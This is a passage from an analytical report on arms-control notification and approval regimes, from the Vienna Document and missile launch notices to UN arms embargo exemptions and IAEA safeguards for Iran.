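The build-up resumed in the autumn. Russia then refused an inspection planned for 24 to 29 January 2022, reportedly because of the pandemic. The inspection rules allow for *force majeure*, an event outside a state's control that makes the visit impossible. But they provide no independent body to decide whether one has occurred, so a government with a plausible excuse can, in practice, refuse an inspection it has promised to accept.

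Meanwhile, Russian units were arriving in Belarus for a joint exercise called Allied Resolve, planned for 10 to 20 February. Russia and Belarus said the exercise was too small to require notice under the Vienna Document. Jens Stoltenberg, NATO's secretary general, expected up to 30,000 Russian combat troops in Belarus, more than three times the threshold for notice. The Baltic states used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to question Belarus, but its reply did not settle their concerns.

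On 11 February Ukraine asked Russia to explain its forces near the border and in occupied Crimea. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, so Ukraine called a meeting, which Russia did not attend. At another meeting on 18 February, the American ambassador, Michael Carpenter, estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine. On 20 February, the day Allied Resolve was due to end, Belarus announced that the Russian troops there would stay. Russia invaded on 24 February, and part of the force in Belarus advanced south towards Kyiv.

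### Whether the system failed

Critics can point out that every step of the procedure was used and Russia invaded anyway. Russia ignored the request, skipped the meetings and faced no penalty for either. The false description of the exercise in Belarus may even have helped Russia, by giving the troops an ordinary reason to be within reach of Kyiv.

The Stockholm negotiators had a narrower aim, which they described as reducing the danger of armed conflict and of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". In February 2022 Russia was preparing a deliberate attack, not a harmless exercise that Ukraine's neighbours had misread. A requirement to give notice will not stop a government that has decided on war, and a veto would hardly have worked better, since Russia was about to break a far more serious prohibition.

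The system's defenders therefore judge it by whether it gives warning. A state can usually explain an innocent exercise easily, so a refusal to explain is evidence that the exercise has another purpose. Eleven days before the invasion, Ukraine had it on record that Russia had given no explanation, and every participating state knew this.

How strongly that silence pointed to an invasion depends on how often governments stay silent when they are not planning to attack. Suppose an observer in early February thought invasion and bluff equally likely, and expected Russia to refuse to answer in 95 per cent of cases before an invasion. If a bluffing Russia would refuse in only 10 per cent of cases, its refusal raises the chance of invasion from 50 to about 90 per cent. If it would refuse in 70 per cent of cases, the chance rises only to about 58 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the second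 case is closer to the record, because Russia had also stayed away in April 2021 and no invasion followed.

The governments concerned also had better evidence by then. Commercial satellites had photographed the camps, and the United States had been warning publicly of an invasion for weeks. States had found the troops without any notice from Russia, using their own satellites, radar and similar equipment, which diplomats call national technical means. Russia's intention was still uncertain. Ukraine's government did not treat the silence as proof, and it called up reservists only on 22 February.

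The alarm reading is right about which way the evidence points but overstates how strong it is. The procedure did make Russia's position harder to defend, because the government insisted it was only training but had passed up three chances to say so to those who asked. That helped Ukraine diplomatically, but it probably changed few estimates of what Russia would do.

Russia's silence would have been a clearer warning if Russia had usually answered requests for an explanation. Each unexplained snap check and each exercise declared just under a threshold made further silence less unusual. Oleg Shakirov's 2019 paper on reforming the Vienna Document, from the Moscow-based PIR Center (2022), describes the document as one of the few existing mechanisms of military and political co-operation in Europe. Around 2019, Western governments proposed lower thresholds, more inspections and tighter rules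 for snap exercises. Russia refused to negotiate on these proposals while, in its view, NATO was trying to contain it.

### What still applies

The Vienna Document has no expiry date, and the 2011 edition remains the current text. Since 2023 Russia has not taken part in the yearly exchange of military data, and foreign inspectors no longer make regular visits to Russia. Most other participants still exchange data and inspect one another. This keeps the procedures working, but most of these governments already had little to fear from each other.

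Belarus kept up more of the old practice than Russia did. Before the Zapad 2025 exercise in September, it first said about 13,000 troops would take part, then lowered the figure to about 7,000, which was below even the threshold for notice. It still received foreign observers, including two American officers. On the last day, Vladimir Putin said that 100,000 people were taking part at 41 training grounds. His figure included the exercise in Russia, and the observers in Belarus had no way to check it.

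Governments send their individual exercise notices over a closed OSCE network, so outsiders cannot count how many Russia still gives in 2026. Russia is still separately committed to announcing long-range missile launches, and those notices have continued more reliably than the ones about exercises.

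## Ballistic missile launches

In its first few minutes, a test of a long-range missile looks much like the start of an attack. A ballistic missile burns its engines briefly and then coasts along an arc to its target. One fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. A flight between India and Pakistan lasts three to four minutes, according to Rahul Bedi, a defence analyst quoted by AFP. Leaders who believe an attack has begun may want to fire their own missiles before those missiles are destroyed, and they have only part of the flight time to decide.

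When a state gives notice the day before a test, the crews who watch for launches know what to expect. Giving notice takes the state very little extra work, because a test takes weeks to prepare anyway. But it removes only one cause of false alarms. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023) recall in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* that in September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that did not exist, and that one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. Advance notice could not have prevented that false alarm, because there were no launches to announce.

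### The agreement of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union already had to announce some launches, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*. A 1971 agreement required each side to announce a launch only if the missile would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. From 1972, each side also had to warn ships and aircraft away from danger areas on the high seas, but the warning did not have to mention a missile. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty, would have covered more launches from land but none from submarines, and it never came into force.

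President Ronald Reagan proposed notice of all long-range launches in 1982. Negotiators wrote the idea into the draft of START, a larger treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals. START was still unfinished in May 1988, but the two sides' wording on launches was very similar, so the United States suggested signing that part separately. The foreign ministers signed it on 31 May, and it took effect the same day.

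The agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. At least 24 hours ahead, the launching state must give the planned date, the launch area and the impact area. For a submarine launch, it can name just a sea or a quarter of an ocean as the launch area, which keeps the submarine's position secret. The state gives the impact area as map coordinates and decides how large to draw it. It does not have to name the type of missile or explain the purpose of the launch.

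If the United States plans to fire a missile from California towards the Marshall Islands on 10 June, it must tell Moscow by 9 June. The notice then stays valid for four days, so if bad weather delays the launch until 12 June, the United States need not send a new one. It does not have to report a cancellation either. Russian crews may therefore wait for a launch that has been cancelled, but this does no harm.

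Russia cannot object to the launch, and the agreement provides for consultations only on how the notification system works. The agreement sets no limit on the number or size of missiles, so a country can report a launch honestly without revealing a violation of it. Reporting the Bismarck's true size would have revealed a treaty violation.

### The risk reduction centres

The notices travel through two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the governments agreed in September 1987 to set up. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence. A direct link connects them, and staff work around the clock. When a message reaches Washington, duty officers translate it immediately and pass it to the agencies that need it. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, staff at the two centres also contact each other every two hours to test the line.

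Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had promoted a broader version in 1983, in which the centres would also have helped to manage crises and hosted discussions of nuclear doctrine. The governments agreed only to a message service. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the centres were never meant to manage crises, and leaders have a separate hotline for that purpose.

The message service still proved useful in an emergency. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on higher alert while the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". No treaty required this message, but the line was open and staff at both ends used it every day.

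A more ambitious plan failed. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share information from their countries' warning systems. A second agreement that December would have extended launch notices to shorter-range missiles and space rockets. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) write that talks on implementing both agreements stalled in 2001 over funding, liability, taxes and American missile defence. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last longer than broad and intrusive ones. The 1988 agreement required only a message before each launch, whereas the joint centre needed a building, a budget and legal protection for foreign staff, any of which could delay it.

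### Why a missing notice is easy to detect

Governments cannot easily hide the launch of a long-range missile, though they can split a military exercise into smaller ones or understate the weight of a ship. Satellites detect the heat of the missile's engines as it climbs, and ground radars then track its path. The United States uses both (EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, 2023). Computers can use the missile's speed and direction to estimate where it will land.

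The crews watching for launches can check everything the notice has to contain: the date, the launch area and the impact area. If a country launches a missile without notice, they know within minutes. They can also see if the missile heads for a different ocean from the one in the notice. The 1988 agreement therefore works with national technical means alone, without inspectors.

Warning satellites cannot detect what kind of warhead a missile carries. Few countries have these satellites, so most countries under a missile's path cannot check a launch notice for themselves.

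### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

In January 1995 Norwegian scientists prepared to launch a large research rocket, the Black Brant XII, and followed the usual procedure of telling the Russian foreign ministry in advance. For reasons still unknown, the message never reached the defence ministry or the crews of the early-warning system. Russian officers mistook the rocket for an attack by American submarine-launched missiles. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, President Boris Yeltsin and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the "nuclear briefcases" used to order a strike.

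The Norwegian scientists had sent an accurate notice in time. But Norway was not a party to the 1988 agreement, which did not cover research rockets anyway, so the notice went to a civilian ministry that had to pass it on to a military one. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it through the Russian risk reduction centre. This is likely because the centre belongs to the defence ministry, but someone there would still have had to tell the radar crews.

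The Norwegians had no way of knowing that their message had not reached Russia's warning crews. They might have found out if Russia had been required to confirm that the crews had received it. The 1988 agreement does not require this either, and relies on the centres to pass messages on.

### India and Pakistan, Russia and China, and the Hague Code

Other governments have since copied the idea of a launch notice with different limits. None of these arrangements lets the recipient stop a launch.

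| | US-Soviet agreement, 1988 | Hague Code, 2002 | India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Russia-China agreement, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles and space rockets, without firm definitions | Test flights of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | Ballistic missiles with a range above 2,000 km, in certain directions, and space rockets |
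| Minimum notice | 24 hours | None fixed | Three days before a five-day launch window | 24 hours |
| Main contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Class of missile, launch window, launch area, direction | Launch window, and a statement that the test respects the distance limits | Category of missile, date and time, launch area, impact area |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |

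India and Pakistan also limit where tests can take place. The *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, as published by the Indian Ministry of External Affairs, requires launch sites to be at least 40 kilometres from both the border and the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. The missile may not cross either line or fly within 40 kilometres of it, and must come down at least 75 kilometres away. If a missile heads for the border, the other side therefore knows it is not a permitted test. Alberque and colleagues still see a danger in the five-day window, because a government can fire several missiles in that time and could hide the start of an attack among the tests.

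The two countries send the notices through their foreign ministries and High Commissions, a route similar to that of the Norwegian notice that failed to reach the right people. If the same thing happened here, there would be even less time to correct the mistake, because a missile's flight would last only three or four minutes.

The agreement leaves out cruise missiles, which are powered throughout their flight and can change course, as Arms Control Today explains. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. Including cruise missiles in the agreement would not have helped, because India could not have given advance notice of an accidental launch. It could have used a hotline as soon as it knew of the launch, but it acknowledged it only 48 hours later.

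Under a bilateral agreement, Russia and China each give notice before firing a missile roughly towards the other, and report the launch within 48 hours afterwards. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010) lists the directions covered as west, north-west, north and north-east for Chinese launches, and east, north-east, south and south-east for Russian ones. Russia wanted the agreement because China fires most of its intercontinental test missiles to the north or north-east. In December 2020 the two governments extended the agreement for ten years, according to China's State Council (2020).

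An unusual clause lets each side skip some advance notices. Each could skip one in the first five years and can now skip two a year. So if Russian radar detects an unannounced Chinese missile, the launch may still be legal. The clause probably made the agreement easier for both militaries to accept, but it makes a missing notice a weaker warning than it would be between Russia and the United States.

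The Hague Code of Conduct is open to every state, and 145 have joined, but China, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Pakistan have not. Participation is voluntary and every decision requires consensus, so a single member can block a stricter rule (text reproduced in EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, *Key documents about the HCoC*, 2021). Members promise to exchange notices before launches but have no deadline for sending them.

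Russia sent notices under the Code from 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not sending any. The American government had been waiting for the joint centre and its companion agreement. It agreed to start in 2010, partly to encourage Russia to resume, according to an Associated Press report in The Moscow Times. Sending a notice takes little effort, but Russia still wanted something in return. Outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since, because members keep the notices confidential.

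### The strike on Dnipro

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, after first warning the United States. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said Russia had sent the warning automatically through the risk reduction centre 30 minutes before the launch. He added that Russia had no duty to send it, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile and the 1988 agreement covers only longer-range ones.

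The warning gave the American crews a reason to expect a large missile from Russia that was not aimed at the United States or its allies. Half an hour is enough for that if the centre passes the message on immediately. The crews could then check the missile's flight path against the warning.

But the warning gave the United States no right to object, and Russia sent it to Washington, not to the people under attack. The Oreshnik can carry conventional or nuclear warheads, and the warning could not prove which kind this one carried, so until it landed the Americans had to rely on Russia's word and their own judgement. The warning made a misunderstanding with the United States less likely, which also made it safer for Russia to use the missile.

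### China's Pacific tests

China fired an intercontinental missile more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific on 25 September 2024, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. China said it had told the "relevant countries" beforehand. According to Alberque and colleagues, press reports listed these countries as the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. French Polynesia complained that it had received no notice, although France reportedly had.

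Sources disagree about whether the 2024 missile was launched from land or from a submarine. *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes both the 2024 and 2026 tests as submarine launches. But China's defence ministry, which Alberque and colleagues cite, said that the Rocket Force carried out the 2024 launch. That missile almost certainly came from land, because the Rocket Force operates China's land-based missiles, while the navy runs its missile submarines.

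In the second test, on 6 July 2026, China fired what appeared to be a submarine-launched missile from a nuclear submarine, according to Jiji Press' *41 Nations Call for Advance Notice of Missile Launches* (2026). Taiwanese sources said it landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. China told Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea several hours ahead, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests* (2026). It also closed the test area to ships and aircraft. The U.S. State Department complained that it had received only a few hours' notice, with too little detail.

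On 11 August, 41 governments responded with a joint statement at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (Finnish Foreign Ministry, 2026) calls on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile tests and space launches, including the class of missile and the launch window, area and direction. It also calls for clear warnings to ships and aircraft. The signatories include the United States, Britain and France, but not Russia and India, which also belong to the Hague Code.

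China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political". According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), he argued that China had given its earlier notices voluntarily and was not bound by that practice or by a code it had never joined. He also criticised the United States' record on notices.

He was right that the Hague Code does not bind China. The 41 governments also asked for more than the Code requires of its members, since the Code sets no deadline. But China can manage a 24-hour rule, because it accepted one with Russia in 2009. It also had to know the danger area in advance to close it to ships and aircraft, so it could have sent that information to other governments earlier.

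China may have reasons that the ambassador did not give. Alberque and colleagues suggest that it fears a notice would help American intelligence watch the test. A full day's notice gives a foreign ship or aircraft more time to get into position than a few hours' notice does. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk in return for notice of each other's tests. China would gain less from such an exchange with the United States, whose Pacific tests do not threaten Chinese territory. It might still benefit if the exchange covered American launches that could worry its warning crews, or if its neighbours offered something else in return.

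In the autumn of 2014, the defence ministries of China and the United States signed a memorandum on announcing military activities in general. It is not binding and does not oblige either side to announce any particular activity. The two militaries can use it to exchange information when both want to, but it gave the United States no right to earlier notice of the July 2026 launch.

### After New START

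New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under it. Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in February 2023 but said it was still announcing its missile launches.

The 1988 agreement does not depend on New START. It has no expiry date, and either side must give 12 months' notice to leave. A related agreement has been in force since 1990. Every year, it requires each country to announce one major exercise of its strategic forces, including heavy bombers, at least 14 days ahead, according to Nonpro Archive's *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990).

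ECFR reports that the two countries still carry out a range of such measures. The notices are confidential, so Alberque and colleagues infer that they continue, mainly from the fact that neither country has accused the other of stopping. This is fairly good evidence for launch notices, because each country can see the other's launches and would know if one came without notice. It is weaker evidence for exercise notices, because the two governments can disagree about what counts as a major exercise.

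On 19 November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and signed a short declaration. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), as published by Global Times, repeats that nobody can win a nuclear war and says that the three countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". It sets no date or agenda for the talks and does not mention launch notices.

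ECFR considers a launch notification agreement between the United States, Russia and China one of the more realistic results, because Russia already has agreements with the other two and only one between China and the United States is missing. China would have to give Washington the 24 hours' notice it already gives Moscow, three months after it rejected the same request in Geneva.

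## Arms deliveries under United Nations embargoes

The United Nations arms embargo on the Central African Republic used both notice and approval, unlike missile launch notification, which gives the notified state no right to forbid the launch. A supplier needed approval for some weapons, had to give notice of others, and could send a few items without either.

The Security Council imposed the embargo in December 2013, nine months after the Séléka rebel alliance seized the capital, Bangui. The Council wanted to keep weapons from armed groups while letting the government rebuild its army and police.

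Arms control treaties bind only the states that agree to them, but the fifteen-member Security Council can impose an embargo that binds every UN member under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It used the same power to require approval for some of Iran's nuclear purchases. All UN members accepted the Charter when they joined, but neither the Central African government nor the countries whose exports the embargo restricted had to agree to its rules.

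### Three classes of delivery

A sanctions committee made up of all fifteen members of the UN Security Council handled exemptions from the embargo. The Council's *Implementation Assistance Notice* (2019) sets out the rules in force that October.

| Requirement | Main items | Earliest delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Weapons above 14.5 mm for the army and police, and anything not listed elsewhere | Once the committee had agreed |
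| Notice | Weapons of 14.5 mm or less for the army and police, training, non-lethal equipment, and small arms for certain wildlife rangers | 20 days after the notice |
| Neither | Supplies for UN peacekeepers, European Union trainers and French forces, and helmets and flak jackets that UN staff, journalists and aid workers brought for their own use | At any time |

No exemption covered armed groups. Weapons for the army and police also had to serve the reform of the security forces, whatever their size.

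The Council had twice moved items from approval to notice. In January 2016 it moved training and non-lethal equipment for the security forces. On 12 September 2019, in resolution 2488, it moved weapons with a calibre (the inner width of the barrel) of 14.5 millimetres or less. The largest common Soviet-designed machine guns have this calibre, so notice became enough for nearly every gun a soldier carries.

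Suppliers had to give the committee the same kinds of details in a notice as in a request: the manufacturer, type, calibre, quantity and serial numbers of the weapons, the delivery date and route, the unit that would use the weapons and where it would store them. After resolution 2488, the committee could therefore learn as much about a shipment of rifles as before, but could no longer refuse the shipment.

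### How one member can block

The committee decides by consensus, so a single member can stop any delivery that needs approval. Under the UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023), the chair can circulate a proposed decision in writing and give members five working days to object. If nobody does, the committee has approved it, and later objections do not count. The supplier still needs the committee's express approval, but members can consent by staying silent.

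A member that is not ready to object can place a "hold" on the proposal, which keeps it pending. Under the 2023 guidelines, a hold can last up to six months, and the committee can extend it by one month in extraordinary circumstances. After that, the proposal counts as approved unless the member turns its hold into an objection. A hold also ends when the member leaves the Council, as the ten elected members do after two years.

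If the members cannot agree, the chair may pass the question to the Security Council. There, nine votes can overrule an elected member, but any of the five permanent members can veto the decision.

Consensus also lets a member with a stake in the conflict block decisions. Rwanda sat on the Security Council in 2013 and 2014, while UN experts were reporting links between Rwanda and an armed group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Vorrath (2024) writes in *UN Arms Embargoes under Scrutiny* that the Congo sanctions committee's work almost stopped in those years.

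### The Russian request of 2017

In October 2017 the Central African president, Faustin-Archange Touadéra, asked Russia for weapons. Russia proposed to equip two battalions (1,300 men) that the European Union had recently trained. France blocked a first request in November because of concerns about storage.

AFP's *US, Britain, France seek details on Russian arms to C. Africa* (2017) describes a new request that Russia submitted in December. Russia said the army would keep the weapons under tight security and that new storage units could go to the provinces, where most of the fighting was. It planned three deliveries, on 18 December, 1 February and 1 April. According to AFP's *UN gives green light on Russia arms to volatile Central African Republic* (2017), Russia offered the safer warehouses and staggered deliveries in response to France's objection.

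The United States, Britain and France then asked for a hold while they sought more information. The Americans wanted the serial numbers so they could track the weapons. Britain and the United States stressed that they were only asking for information. The committee granted the exemption on 15 December, two days after the three countries asked for the hold.

France had used its veto to get better terms, and Russia had an incentive to offer them because it could not lawfully deliver anything without French consent. But someone still had to check that the army kept to those terms. The UN's *Midterm report of the Panel of Experts on the Central African Republic* (Esmenjaud, De Groof and colleagues, 2018) covered this seven months later. Nine aircraft had brought weapons and ammunition to Bangui between 26 January and 7 February. Everyone involved had repeatedly promised to help with a detailed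 inspection of the stockpile, but the inspection had not yet taken place. The few boxes the experts did see matched the list Russia had given the committee.

Once the weapons had arrived, France could no longer use this request to insist on an inspection, but it could still hold up the next request. In June 2018 the Central African defence minister asked for Chinese weapons, and France, Britain and the United States put the request on hold, according to Shephard Media's *CAR rebels rearm after military gets Russia weapons*. The Americans and French questioned the need for anti-aircraft weapons, anti-personnel grenades and rockets, and the British disliked a plan to send the shipment through Cameroon without an escort. The EU's training mission and the UN peacekeepers had supported the request (Times Aerospace's *No deal on lifting CAR arms embargo*).

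Russia sent instructors as well as weapons, and it only had to notify the committee about the instructors. On 26 December 2017 it told the committee that 5 military and 170 civilian instructors would train Central African forces for a year. By 2021 the experts had sources who estimated that there were between 800 and 2,100 instructors, well above the official figure. The instructors were supposed to be unarmed, but they took part in combat. If France had been able to veto the deployment, it could have demanded a limit on the number of instructors, but Russia could have exceeded an approved number as easily as a notified one.

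The experts also found that the approved Russian deliveries had pushed rebel groups to build up their own stockpiles, Reuters reported. Safer storage of the approved weapons could not prevent this.

### The same shipment before and after 2019

AFP's reports list the weapons in the Russian request but not their calibres, so the table uses the calibres of common Soviet and Russian models to classify the weapons under the rules before and after resolution 2488.

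| Weapons | Number | Usual calibre | Before September 2019 | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pistols | 900 | 9 mm | Approval | Notice |
| Assault rifles | 5,200 | 5.45 or 7.62 mm | Approval | Notice |
| Sniper rifles | 140 | 7.62 mm, or 12.7 mm for heavy models | Approval | Notice |
| Kalashnikov machine guns | 840 | 5.45 or 7.62 mm | Approval | Notice |
| Rocket-propelled grenade launchers | 270 | 40 mm | Approval | Approval |
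| Anti-aircraft guns | 20 | 14.5 or 23 mm | Approval | Notice at 14.5 mm, approval at 23 mm |

Of the 7,370 weapons in the table, at least 7,080, or 96 per cent, would have required only notice instead of approval. Whether the 20 anti-aircraft guns would still have needed approval depends on their calibre, which is 14.5 millimetres in one widely exported Soviet design and 23 millimetres in another. The request also included mortars, which would still have needed approval, and hand grenades. Hand grenades have no calibre, so a cautious supplier would have asked for approval.

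Anyone holding a weapon can measure its calibre, which makes calibre easier to check than the weight of a battleship like the Bismarck, which nobody could measure from the quay. But calibre is a poor guide to which weapons will be diverted. Rifles and pistols are easier to steal, hide and sell than an anti-aircraft gun, and the committee could no longer refuse their delivery.

Notice would not necessarily have been faster for Russia. To deliver on 18 December 2017 under the 2019 rule, Russia would have had to send its notice by 28 November. Under the approval rule, it received an answer on 15 December to a request that AFP had first reported three days earlier. Notice would mainly have given Russia certainty, because it would have known the earliest delivery date in advance and France could not have changed it.

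The other members could still have questioned a notice, because Russia wanted to send 5,200 assault rifles for 1,300 men, or four each. Russia did tell the committee that the country needed a larger army, and the experts later found that some of the weapons had also gone to the presidential guard, the police, the gendarmerie and the justice ministry.

### From notice to no control

France, which had blocked the first Russian request, drafted resolution 2488 (AFP's *UN eases arms embargo on Central African Republic* (2019)). The Council adopted it unanimously after a UN progress report found that the rebels were better armed than the government.

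The Council kept extending the list of items that needed only notice. By June 2020 the list included military vehicles that were unarmed or had weapons of 14.5 millimetres or less, as the Government of Canada's *Regulations Implementing the United Nations Resolutions on the Central African Republic* (2020) show. In July 2021 the Council added 60- and 82-millimetre mortars, according to a UN press release circulated by the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2021).

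In July 2023 the Council ended the notice requirement for the government's forces. Thirteen members voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained because they wanted to end the whole embargo. Most diplomats did not know until the vote whether Russia would use its veto (Lederer, *UN lifts last restriction on arms for Central African Republic government*). A year later the Council formally ended the embargo on the country but kept the ban on arming its rebel groups. The Associated Press called the change largely symbolic (*UN ends arms embargo for Central African Republic*). The ban on arming rebel groups was still in force in 2025, when the British government updated its own rules to match (UK Government, *The Central African Republic (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*).

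The voting rules help explain why the controls loosened. In the committee, France could stop a shipment by objecting. But the embargo had to be renewed periodically, and a Russian or Chinese veto would have ended it for the rebels as well. Governments that wanted to keep the embargo therefore had a reason to make concessions at each renewal.

### Somalia and Libya

In December 2023 the UN Security Council lifted its arms embargo on Somalia's federal government, but resolution 2713 kept some rules for deliveries to the country's regional governments and to private security companies. The federal government must notify the Council's sanctions committee at least five working days before a delivery of weapons listed in Annex A, and the delivery may go ahead if the committee makes no "negative decision". It gives the same notice for items in Annex B, but only for the committee's information.

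Annex A therefore uses a silence rule. Before late 2022, some deliveries to Somalia had needed the committee's express approval.

It is less clear whether one member can still block a delivery. Sanctions committees usually decide by consensus. On a strict reading, all fifteen members would have to agree on a negative decision, so one member could no longer stop a delivery alone. If the committee instead treats one objection as a refusal, each member can still block a delivery alone but must object within five days.

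Submitting the notices also gives the federal government some control over the regions. If it refuses to send one, a regional government may have no lawful way to receive the weapons. Within 30 days of a delivery, the federal government must also report what arrived, with serial numbers, and where the weapons are.

The Security Council can also replace notice with approval, as it did in Libya. In September 2011, after recognising the rebels' National Transitional Council, the Security Council allowed arms deliveries to the new authorities with advance notice. Militias ended up with some of the weapons, and fighting spread in 2014. That August, the Security Council again required committee approval for arms deliveries. Among the four embargoes that Vorrath examined in detail, this was the only time in ten years that the Security Council had tightened the rules for a recognised government.

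UN Security Council guidance from about 2024 still required approval for lethal weapons for the Libyan authorities. It applied a silence rule to small arms that UN staff, journalists and aid workers brought in temporarily for their own use. Non-lethal equipment for the government needed neither notice nor approval.

### Missing notices and missing weapons

Satellites can detect a missile launch but cannot count the rifles in an aircraft's hold, so UN experts have to work backwards from the weapons they find. If peacekeepers take a rifle from a rebel and its serial number appears in a past delivery notice, the rifle probably came from government stocks, and the experts can ask who lost it. If the number isn't in any notice, the rifle may have crossed the border illegally or come from a government delivery that nobody reported.

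Vorrath reviewed the experts' final reports from 2016 to 2022 on the Central African Republic, Congo, Libya and Somalia, and found repeated breaches of the rules on notice and approval:

- China's armed forces, a Chinese state-owned arms company and private firms made eight transfers of military equipment to Congo between January 2015 and January 2019 without notice. Until at least 2019, Congolese official documents recorded some payments for foreign military equipment and training as purchases of agricultural goods.
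- Notices of deliveries to Somalia from China, the United States, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Djibouti were consistently late or incorrect, according to a 2018 report.
- UN member states supplied patrol boats to Libya under the exemption for non-lethal equipment, and the boats were later upgraded for military use.

Some of these failures may have been honest mistakes, since suppliers and receiving governments did not always know which of them had to send the notice, and the Council left states to interpret parts of the rules themselves. But a government that records weapons as farm supplies is deliberately hiding them.

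The experts rely on seizures, documents and informants, so they probably missed other deliveries. Their reports are also not enough to determine whether suppliers obeyed the approval rules more often than the notice rules. Illegal deliveries were especially extensive in Libya, where approval had been required since 2014, but Libya also had a war in which several foreign governments were arming rival sides.

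Suppliers faced few consequences if the experts caught them. By the end of 2022 the Council and its committee had placed 20 names on the Somalia sanctions list, only three of them for breaking the arms embargo.

Weapons went missing after they arrived, even when the notices were correct. Somalia's federal forces received more than 20,000 weapons and 13 million rounds of ammunition between 2013 and September 2016. The experts later found a significant gap between the number of weapons the government had officially received and the number it had given to the army. In several countries, soldiers sold weapons or passed them to allied armed groups, and rebels stole others.

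### The governments' complaint

The Central African government complained that it had to ask permission to arm its soldiers while its enemies smuggled in weapons freely. The experts agreed that smugglers were bringing weapons from Sudan and Congo to former Séléka fighters. But they pointed out that the embargo's exemptions already allowed the government to equip its forces, and they suspected that the embargo had become an excuse for blaming the UN for the violence.

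The governments also complained that the embargoes hurt their standing. The Central African government regarded even the last formal reference to the embargo as an unfair blemish, and Somalia's government called its embargo a stigma. In late 2022 the Council renamed the Somalia sanctions after the militant group Al-Shabaab, partly to show that they were not aimed at the government. Congo's government objected even though its foreign suppliers only had to give notice, so removing the veto does not necessarily satisfy a government that feels singled out.

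Supporters of control pointed to the risk that government weapons would end up with armed groups. Around 2015, most of the Central African armed groups' equipment seems to have come from state arsenals. The Council can also use the prospect of lifting an embargo to press for reform. In December 2022, it lifted the remaining restrictions on Congo's government and, in the same resolution, called on Congo to report on how it managed its weapons and ammunition.

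The sovereignty complaint is stronger against a veto than against a notice requirement. A 20-day wait is a small burden on an army that is years from full strength, but a veto lets foreign governments block the army's purchases because of rivalries with each other. France and Russia were competing for influence in the Central African Republic, and France could block Russian weapons while its own forces there were exempt from the embargo.

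The main argument for control is that weapons go missing after delivery, when it is too late to refuse the shipment. Serial numbers, storage inspections and reports after delivery address this problem more directly, and the Council can require them without giving anyone a veto. France might not have obtained Russia's storage promises without a veto, but seven months later the inspection that would have tested those promises had still not happened.

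Since July 2023, suppliers to the Central African government have not had to give the committee serial numbers. If an armed group is found with one of the army's new rifles, the experts will have no notice to check it against.

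## Nuclear plants and Iran's nuclear purchases

A government that plans a nuclear plant must usually tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it does not need the Agency's permission to build. Iran has long had to give this notice. From 2016 to 2025, it also needed approval from a group of governments to buy many nuclear goods abroad.

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 not to make them. These countries must accept "safeguards", the inspections and record-keeping that the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Iran's safeguards agreement took effect in May 1974, and the IAEA published it as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974).

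### What the Agency may do with a design

Iran must give the Agency "design information" about each nuclear plant. This includes the plant's location, purpose and capacity, the layout of the main equipment, the path that nuclear material takes through the plant, and the operator's plans for tracking that material. The Agency uses the information to decide where to take measurements and put cameras and seals. It can also send inspectors to check that the building matches the drawings. If Iran considers a drawing too sensitive to send abroad, the Agency must be ready to study it in Iran.

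The Agency cannot use the information to reject a design or delay the work. Under Article 4, it must apply safeguards in a way that avoids hampering Iran's economic and technological development. A state can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine's reactor. It must agree with the Agency on timing and reporting, but this agreement "shall not involve any approval" of the activity itself.
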